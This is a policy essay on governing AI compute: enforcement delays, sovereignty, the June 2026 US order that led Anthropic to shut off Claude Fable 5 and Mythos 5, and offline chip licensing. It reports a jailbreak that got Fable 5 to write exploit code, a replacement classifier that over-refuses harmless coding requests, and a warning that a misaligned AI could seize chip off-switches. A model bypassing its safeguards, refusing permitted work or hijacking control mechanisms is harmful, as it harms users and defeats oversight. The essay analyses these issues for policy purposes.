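# Real-time enforcement, national sovereignty and operator flexibility in the governance of AI computing power

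## What is being traded: speed of enforcement, sovereignty and freedom to operate

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Most of the computing power, or "compute", behind AI comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run models. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point, and analysts often express the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak performance. Computing work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which governments have used to set regulatory thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a 2023 US executive order, which the White House revoked in January 2025, set a reporting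 threshold of 10²⁶.

Anyone who writes a rule on AI computing power must decide how quickly to enforce it. A government can have chips or services switched off at once, or it can rely on slower means such as expiring licences, remote checks and visits by inspectors. Faster and more central enforcement gives violators less time to act, but it also gives an outside party power over other people's computers and exposes their operators to interruption.

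### Why chips, and where a rule can take hold

The standard argument for regulating hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Computing power is easier to regulate than data, algorithms and trained models, which are files that anyone who holds them can copy. It can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and a handful of companies control its supply.

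Secrecy does not hide the largest AI data centers. The top site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, draws about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and some company disclosures to estimate the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

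Excludability means that a seller can withhold a physical object, and the record for AI chips is mixed. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on, so there are few suppliers to control. Yet Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

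A rule on AI computing power can be enforced at four points. An export authority can refuse a licence at the point of sale, but it has less control once the chip has shipped. A cloud provider checks who its customers are and can close their accounts, but this does not affect customers who own their chips. Inspectors at a data centre can count machines and read power meters. Finally, the chip itself can carry a restriction in its circuitry or built-in software. Regulators like such restrictions, and buyers distrust them, because they stay with the chip in any country and under any owner.

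### Whose freedom is at stake

Real-time enforcement means blocking or stopping a computation while it runs, or within minutes of a decision. For example, a cloud company might cut off a customer minutes after a regulator's order. Verification means producing evidence of whether someone is keeping a rule, without the power to stop a violation. An inspector might count the chips in a data hall and find 4,000 more than the owner declared, but could not shut them down.

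In chip governance, sovereignty is a state's authority over computing on its own territory, including freedom from shutdown and surveillance by outsiders. A defence ministry has it if no foreign official can halt its servers or find out what they are running. Operational flexibility is the ability of the operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the chips, to use, move, repair, disconnect and repurpose them without asking first. For example, a technician uses this flexibility when replacing a failed chip without telling anyone.

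Much of the policy debate conflates these two freedoms, which should be treated separately. A state wants to prevent foreigners from shutting off its computing power, keep its military and commercial work secret, and have its own law govern what happens on its soil. Buying hardware and housing it locally does not secure all of this. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the "sovereign" packages that large US companies sell to governments and found that they often rearrange dependence on those companies without ending it. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that the services are still exposed to US jurisdiction, which seems right, since the companies would not need to promise a lawsuit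 if such an order could not reach them.

Operators care first about uptime, because idle chips are expensive. The Memphis site described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cost an estimated $35.8 billion. If the owner spreads that sum over 3.9 years, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, each idle day wastes about $25 million. This figure is on the high side because the buildings last longer than the chips, but it leaves out lost revenue. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them, so a shutdown aimed at one company could stop the other two.

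Some operators also run sites with no outside connection, for security, and cannot use a chip there that must contact a server every week. One proposal would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a pre-approved set of neighbours, so operators would need permission for a routine swap of parts. Chips also stay in wide use long after the leading developers have moved on to newer ones, and buyers will pay less for a used chip if its approval may not transfer.

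The two sets of interests can conflict. A government that objects to a foreign off-switch may be happy to control one for companies on its own territory. An operator might accept foreign licensing with little complaint as long as its licenses are always renewed.

### Four questions

The same questions apply to any scheme for enforcing a rule on computing power:

1. How long is the response delay, the time between a violation and the moment someone stops or punishes it?
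2. Who holds the authority to decide?
3. What do outsiders learn from the check?
4. What happens when approval or contact is missing? Fail-closed devices stop; fail-open devices keep working.

Faster enforcement does not always reduce secrecy and independence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for tamper-proof caps that halt a chip automatically once it has performed a preset number of operations. The chip counts its own operations, needs no network connection, sends no report, and stops almost immediately when it reaches the cap. No foreign official has to decide at that moment whether to stop it, because whoever set the limit made that decision years earlier, at the factory.

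That arrangement is fast and private but crude. A counter cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a long weather simulation, and a cap on one chip does not limit how many chips an owner buys. Nobody can lift the cap in an emergency unless the designers include a way to raise it, in which case someone controls that mechanism and the second question applies again.

Suspending a cloud account is almost as quick but works differently. The provider, or a government with power over it, must decide to act and must know something about the customer. Without an order, the service continues. On-site inspections are slower than either method and can expose far more, because inspectors walk through the building, but a missed inspection doesn't interrupt operations.

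### How much work fits into a delay

Whether a given delay matters depends on how much computing a violator can finish in it:

work done = number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip × seconds of delay

If 100,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ per second. They would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to do 10²⁶ operations. A million such chips would need just under 3 days.

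| Response delay | Work by 100,000 chips (FLOP) | Work by 1,000,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip is about 40 per cent of the peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The other 60 per cent allows for time the chips spend waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. Epoch AI's totals for Colossus 2 imply a peak of just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent in 8-bit arithmetic. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic roughly halves a chip's throughput, so the 16-bit peak is about 10¹⁵. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency would finish in half the time. The formula also assumes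 that every chip works on one job without a break, which is the worst case for the enforcer.

Clusters of both sizes exist. At the assumed efficiency, the Horinger site would need about 36 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2, which holds about 440,000 chips of a newer generation than the H100, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s, would need about 2.6 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) starts instead from the estimated size and duration of GPT-4's training. More than 20 such runs a month, each above 10²⁵ FLOP, would total more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month for the largest site of late 2025. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁶ for a site of that size, which is close enough for this purpose.

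The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Like most such figures, this is an outside estimate, because developers increasingly keep them secret. Colossus 2 could repeat the run in about 13 days. With quarterly inspections, it could therefore complete several runs of that size between visits without the inspectors knowing, if the whole site were devoted to them and the inspectors had no other source of information.

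How the exposure changes from year to year depends on whether it is measured against a fixed threshold or against the largest training run of the day. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The amount of work the largest site can do during a one-week delay therefore more than triples each year, and under a fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, the permissible delay keeps shrinking. But the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because developers let their runs go on for longer. A week's delay therefore lets a violator complete no larger a share of the largest current run than it used to.

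Someone who already has a trained model can also break a rule faster by fine-tuning it than by training a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further for a new purpose, and it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing work. One per cent of the computing work used to train Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a million H100s could do in three and a half hours. Monthly checks would not stop fine-tuning on that scale, and even a same-day response may come too late.

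### How far remote enforcement is justified, and how much of it exists

That arithmetic is a reason to act quickly, and the quickest way to reach chips in private hands is to build in a means of disabling them remotely. Sastry and colleagues generally favour compute governance but are wary of this step. They warn that an attacker, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, could take over the disabling mechanism. This could cause large financial losses or, where the chips support something essential, endanger people. They also warn of risks to privacy and of abuse by whoever holds the power. Remote enforcement, they write, "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high", and even then they would confine it to cases where rapid action is especially valuable.

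This warning is a judgement based on general experience with remote kill switches rather than on any trial with AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues do not quantify "extremely high". The nineteen co-authors also disagreed about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Still, the main concern is hard to dismiss, because a thief who stole the regulator's keys could use the switch as quickly as the regulator could.

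Export controls turn away university laboratories along with weapons programmes, because the exporting government cannot see what buyers do with the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips able to prove their location could spare third countries from export bans that a government might otherwise impose for fear of smuggling. This is a serious argument for such chips, since the realistic alternative for those countries to a chip with foreign conditions attached may be no chip. Those countries may not see it that way, however, and O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to want several layers of defence before relaxing any controls.

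Sharing control of the switch among several parties, so that none can act alone, partly addresses the worry about abuse. But Sastry and colleagues point out that if every party must approve a computation, any one of them can block it.

Most of this hardware does not yet exist. Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring (seven), verification (six) and enforcement (seven), and rated the feasibility of each on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because their versions differ in feasibility.

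| Rating | State of the technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, cloud account suspension, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no fundamental research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
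| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Ansari then compared the ratings with what different users need. A national regulator can manage with tools from the top of the table because it has legal power over the cloud companies on its territory. Parties to an international treaty have no such intermediary, and the mechanisms they need most, such as on-chip counting, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature. The main exception is physical inspection, which is ready and well suited to treaties. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough of the world's chips.

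Ansari based the ratings on a personal reading of the published literature, without an expert panel, and classified work may be further along. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari rated remote disablement "requires R&D" for the engineering and "speculative" for the politics, because few states will accept a switch that another state controls. Cloud suspension needs no new hardware and providers use it routinely, so it is the quickest form of enforcement available now, wherever a government has authority over the company that runs the service.

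## An immediate shutdown: the US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disabled its two newest models for all customers worldwide, a few hours after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. The order covered access to models and did not disable any chips. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

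The order is still relevant to computing power because customers can use these models only by sending requests to central data centres. A government with authority over the company can therefore cut off a whole continent within hours, without new hardware.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what look like requests for help with hacking.

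The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that the ban applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

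Late that evening Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disclosed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. By the time *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) was published at 12:25 am, the models were off. The whole process took at most about seven hours.

Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. News outlets have reported that the episode lasted anywhere from two to about three weeks. By Anthropic's dates, the export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the outage continued into a nineteenth day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to reconnect those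 services as quickly as possible.

Lutnick dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published list includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company also trained a new classifier to block the technique that had alarmed officials. It succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

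The 30 June letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. But Anthropic wrote the same day that it was still working with the government on which further partners could have Mythos 5. Officials therefore kept some say over that model in practice after the formal requirement ended.

### Why everyone lost access

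Lutnick's order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic cut off their access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the ban depended on nationality, so it applied to a Canadian student in Ohio and not to an American on holiday in Toronto. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anthropic would also have needed immigration papers. In addition, many people use a model through an employer's account or another company's product, where Anthropic knows the business but not the person typing.

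The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to shut off access for everyone. It risked prosecution if it admitted a forbidden user but faced no penalty under the order for shutting out a permitted one. If a nationality check wrongly cleared one foreign user in a thousand, a service with 100 million foreign users would commit 100,000 violations. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed the order, argued that there was no way to comply with it selectively. That seems right for the night of 12 June, though Anthropic might have readmitted some customers over the following days if officials had agreed on an acceptable check.

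The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June suggests one form such a check could take. The exemption covered listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to the text quoted by Tech Policy Press. Anthropic no longer had to establish each person's nationality and could use its records to check whether a customer was on the list. If officials and the company had drawn up that list before the emergency, those organisations could have kept Mythos 5 throughout.

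Fast enforcement therefore needs an equally fast way to tell permitted use from forbidden use. Without one, the enforcer must either wait or stop all users. An off-switch in a chip would have the same problem.

Sorting users quickly has its own drawback, because a provider must already have collected the information it needs to do so. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls on users' nationality. The government learned almost nothing from the shutdown about who was using Fable 5, because nobody checked. A more precise order would have disrupted fewer people, but many more would have had to provide identity documents.

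### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. David Sacks, who had recently been the White House's adviser on AI, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasoning, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration imposed export controls as a last resort. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

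Sacks had left his post and had often attacked Anthropic in public, so there is reason for some caution about his account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later gave a House committee a more official one. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments.

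Anthropic considered the finding minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But its claim is specific, other researchers could check it, and the reports of Kessler's testimony contain no technical finding that contradicts it.

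If Anthropic is right, the shutdown removed very little danger. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on their own machines. A letter to a company cannot recall those copies. Central shutdown works only on models that remain under central control, and in this case it stopped a commercial service with safeguards while an alternative without them remained available.

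The order was also poorly suited to the government's own fear. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, but Lutnick barred only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to do exactly that, American criminals could have kept using the technique. Anthropic's response went further than the order required, and so closed this gap.

Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Some critics thought the company had brought the order on itself by presenting the first Mythos model as too dangerous for broad release. Others suspected a reprisal. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser,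 wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Outsiders had little basis for judging the motive because no criteria had been published.

### Authority, notice and review

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the department had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

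It is unclear whether the law reaches that far. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable 5 users receive only answers to their prompts.

The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the model. Under the department's own 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not a release, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay also draws an analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers execute, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

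Commerce could reply that access to an AI model reveals more than access to ordinary software does. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that sharing object code is not a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it, so giving access to a model should not be one just because someone could distill it.

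Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count. But a blanket ban on foreign access also depends on the argument that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those outputs, which was the point in dispute. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. This suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

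The letter's citations also don't match the scope of its restriction. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied the restriction to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

How much warning Anthropic received is disputed. Sacks describes an earlier request that the company refused, while the Harvard Law Review essay describes a secret letter that came without warning. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask when his department had first raised its concerns and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what criteria would justify restoring access, how long that decision would take and who would make it. Anthropic's customers could not have known the answers to these questions when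 they lost access to the models.

Kessler testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. One department could therefore stop the service by itself, while a customer or company that applied for a licence to resume might have faced review by four. This is a poor arrangement for an emergency power because it makes a mistaken shutdown easier to impose than to correct.

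Kessler also told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to developers who decline to use the voluntary scheme for early government access that Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Companies would find such requests easier to refuse if the officials making them could not shut down a product the same evening.

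### What customers lost

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers. It is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion sued the US government on 23 June, claiming that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that a company cannot regain the competitive position it loses during a suspension.

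Legion wanted the court to freeze the order, so it had an incentive to describe the damage in the strongest terms. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model. Losing the best model but keeping the next best matters in a fast-moving market, but it is much less serious than losing AI altogether. Press accounts of the lawsuit give no sum for the damage. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but the contract did not keep the model available. The controls ended a week after Legion filed its complaint, so the court had no active order to freeze.

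Some of the other users who lost access were working on security. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when it lost access. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took Mythos 5, a tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, away from people defending against such attacks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of Mythos 5 weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

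After the shutdown, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers have to plan for the same possibility. An operator can prepare for a chip licence that expires on a known date, but nobody could have planned around Lutnick's letter.

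### Europe and the "kill switch"

European users lost both models at the same time as everyone else, although the US government had not accused them of anything. Fears of an American "kill switch" grew. China's government has voiced similar fears about tracking features in US chips. Shortly afterwards Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. He mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced US chips and models, but did not receive even an informal promise.

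In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) argues that Europeans have misread the episode. He describes the order as a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, in his view, it could do so without damaging some of America's most valuable companies. He still thinks the US should guarantee access, because European anxiety about US control undermines Washington's plan for a group of allies that all use American AI, and makes cheap Chinese open-weight models more attractive.

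Reiners is probably right about the motive. The administration retreated within three weeks, and nothing in the public record suggests that it was trying to extract a concession from Europe. But a state's concern about sovereignty goes beyond motive, because the June order showed that Washington could cut Europe off without intending to. A ministry that depends on a foreign model loses access even if the shutdown is an accident, and officials who are not thinking about Europe are unlikely to make an exception for it.

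The shutdown also exposed a weakness in the promise by Microsoft and Amazon to contest European suspension orders in court. In June the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic, which then asked Amazon to withdraw the models everywhere. Amazon's promise, as worded, would not have applied, because nobody had ordered Amazon to do anything. Even a company determined to sue may have to comply while the case proceeds if the order takes effect at once and carries criminal penalties.

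### Could a guarantee bind a later government?

One US administration's promise does not legally bind the next, and recent AI policy has changed often. The 2023 executive order on AI lasted until January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a formal regulation that put model weights under export control. That reversal removed restrictions, but an administration could drop a promise of access in the same way.

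A guarantee might not hold even within a single administration. Jacob Helberg, the official who has most prominently answered Europe's complaints about digital sovereignty, works at the State Department, but the June order came from the Commerce Department, which did not need the State Department's approval. Unless the president or Congress changed that procedure, Commerce could immediately end access that the State Department had promised.

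How much protection a guarantee would give depends on its legal form:

| Form of guarantee | How the United States could undo it |
|---|---|
| Informal assurance | An official with export-control powers acts against it |
| Executive order or regulation | The president or the responsible department revokes it |
| Act of Congress | Congress repeals it, normally with the president's signature |
| Treaty | The president withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law |
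| A copy of the weights on European servers | No remote means, but Washington could block later versions |

An act of Congress would be the most useful of the legal promises. It could require advance notice, written reasons, a fixed end date and an exemption for listed allied institutions, and a later government would have to win a vote to remove them. But Congress would almost certainly keep an exception for emergencies, and Lutnick presented the June order as urgent. The law's value would depend on how narrowly Congress wrote that exception and whether a court could review its use within days.

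Holding the weights gives stronger protection because it does not rely on anyone keeping a promise. A European operator with a working copy and enough chips could keep running the model after a US order. But it would first need Anthropic to consent and the US government not to object, and Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model to which export law applies most clearly. Anthropic would also have to trust the operator to protect the weights from theft and keep the classifiers switched on. If a serious jailbreak appeared, neither Anthropic nor the US government could stop that copy within hours.

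## Chips that need a renewed licence: the offline licensing design

A European operator with its own copy of a model could ignore a letter from Washington, but it would still need chips to run the model. Under a scheme called offline licensing, designers could make those chips work for a limited time and then stop until the owner obtains a new licence. The regulator could then decline to renew a chip's licence, and the chip would stop when the current licence ran out, without a shutdown order.

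Two reports set out the idea in January 2024, one from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS report compared the idea to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Neither report covered the engineering in much detail. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) then worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver quickly.

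### How the firmware design works

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Petrie chose firmware because a manufacturer can update it on chips already sold, whereas new hardware would take two to four years. Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and a year to deployment.

The licence is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that time a processor's work). Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip's owner can read and copy the licence, but any change to it makes the signature invalid.

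From power-on, the chip goes through five steps:

1. Secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. A version counter that only moves upwards keeps the owner from going back to older firmware without the licensing rule.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It must name this chip, carry the regulator's signature and have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
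3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the serial number as used and then adds the allowance to its usage meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The identity number prevents an owner from using a licence on more than one chip, and the serial number prevents its reuse. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip never needs a live connection. A licence can arrive by email or on a memory stick.

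The meter counts clock cycles, whatever the chip is computing. Petrie preferred these to more refined measures because every AI chip can count them, they track running time closely, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Petrie suggests that ignoring the type of work makes the firmware simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work. But it also means that licensing can't reveal how a chip is being used, so the regulator must rely on inspectors, informants or other sources to know whom to refuse a licence.

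### Why expiry works where a stop signal fails

Suppose a regulator learns that a company has moved 5,000 chips to a hidden site. A message telling the chips to stop would have to pass through network equipment that the company controls and could unplug. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device. If licences expire, an owner who blocks messages also blocks renewals, and so has to keep the channel open to keep computing.

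The argument applies to owners who are willing to disobey and are hard to punish. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours because it faced prosecution. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress relies on the same pressure. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Stop signals also work well when the operator wants them to. Nvidia's Sentry can quarantine a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds (Lacsina, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*), and a company protecting its own systems has no reason to block it. Neither approach would do much about a smuggler or a hostile government.

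Like a renewable licence, a factory-set cap on total operations makes a chip stop by default, without anyone sending it a message. So does a rule that the chip must keep confirming its location.

Because the chip stops by default when no licence arrives, it stops when the regulator refuses a licence, but also when a broken cable, a crashed server or an absent clerk delays one. Designers can choose how long the chip waits before it stops, but they cannot make it wait longer for honest owners than for violators. Sending violators a signed refusal that ended the wait early would not help, because they would block it like any other stop signal.

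### What has followed since 2024

The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. It shows that licensed hardware can work at scale among customers who have little reason to cheat. CNAS cautioned that such commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

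Attackers with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat the firmware design, as Petrie acknowledged, although doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be much harder than on one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes new hardware to address this weakness. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread throughout the chip, and each controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. A block works only while it has an allowance, and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100.

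In the newer design, each block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the authority, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The firmware design lets an owner store many licences for later, but under the newer one the owner can build up a reserve only by asking the authority for it, and loses the reserve when the power goes off.

Petrie's firmware paper was about export controls, and US Representative Bill Foster similarly argues in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* for a mechanism that would make a smuggled chip "cease operating". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider use for offline licensing, as part of a plan to halt large training runs worldwide. In that case, the regulator would withhold licences from everyone, including owners who had done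 nothing wrong.

Petrie's one-year timetable assumed a willing manufacturer, and hardware off-switches still lack a working prototype, according to Ansari's ratings. Nvidia is introducing verification instead. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud providers outside the United States must prove where their Nvidia chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that Nvidia will send inspectors.

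The delay matters because chips without a licensing mechanism keep accumulating. A firmware update could in principle add one to these chips, but their owners would have to install a restriction on their own property. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would work on an owner who already has enough chips and doesn't plan to buy more from the same supplier.

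### How long should a licence last?

At 1.7 billion cycles per second, an assumed speed close to that of an H100, Petrie's example licence lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

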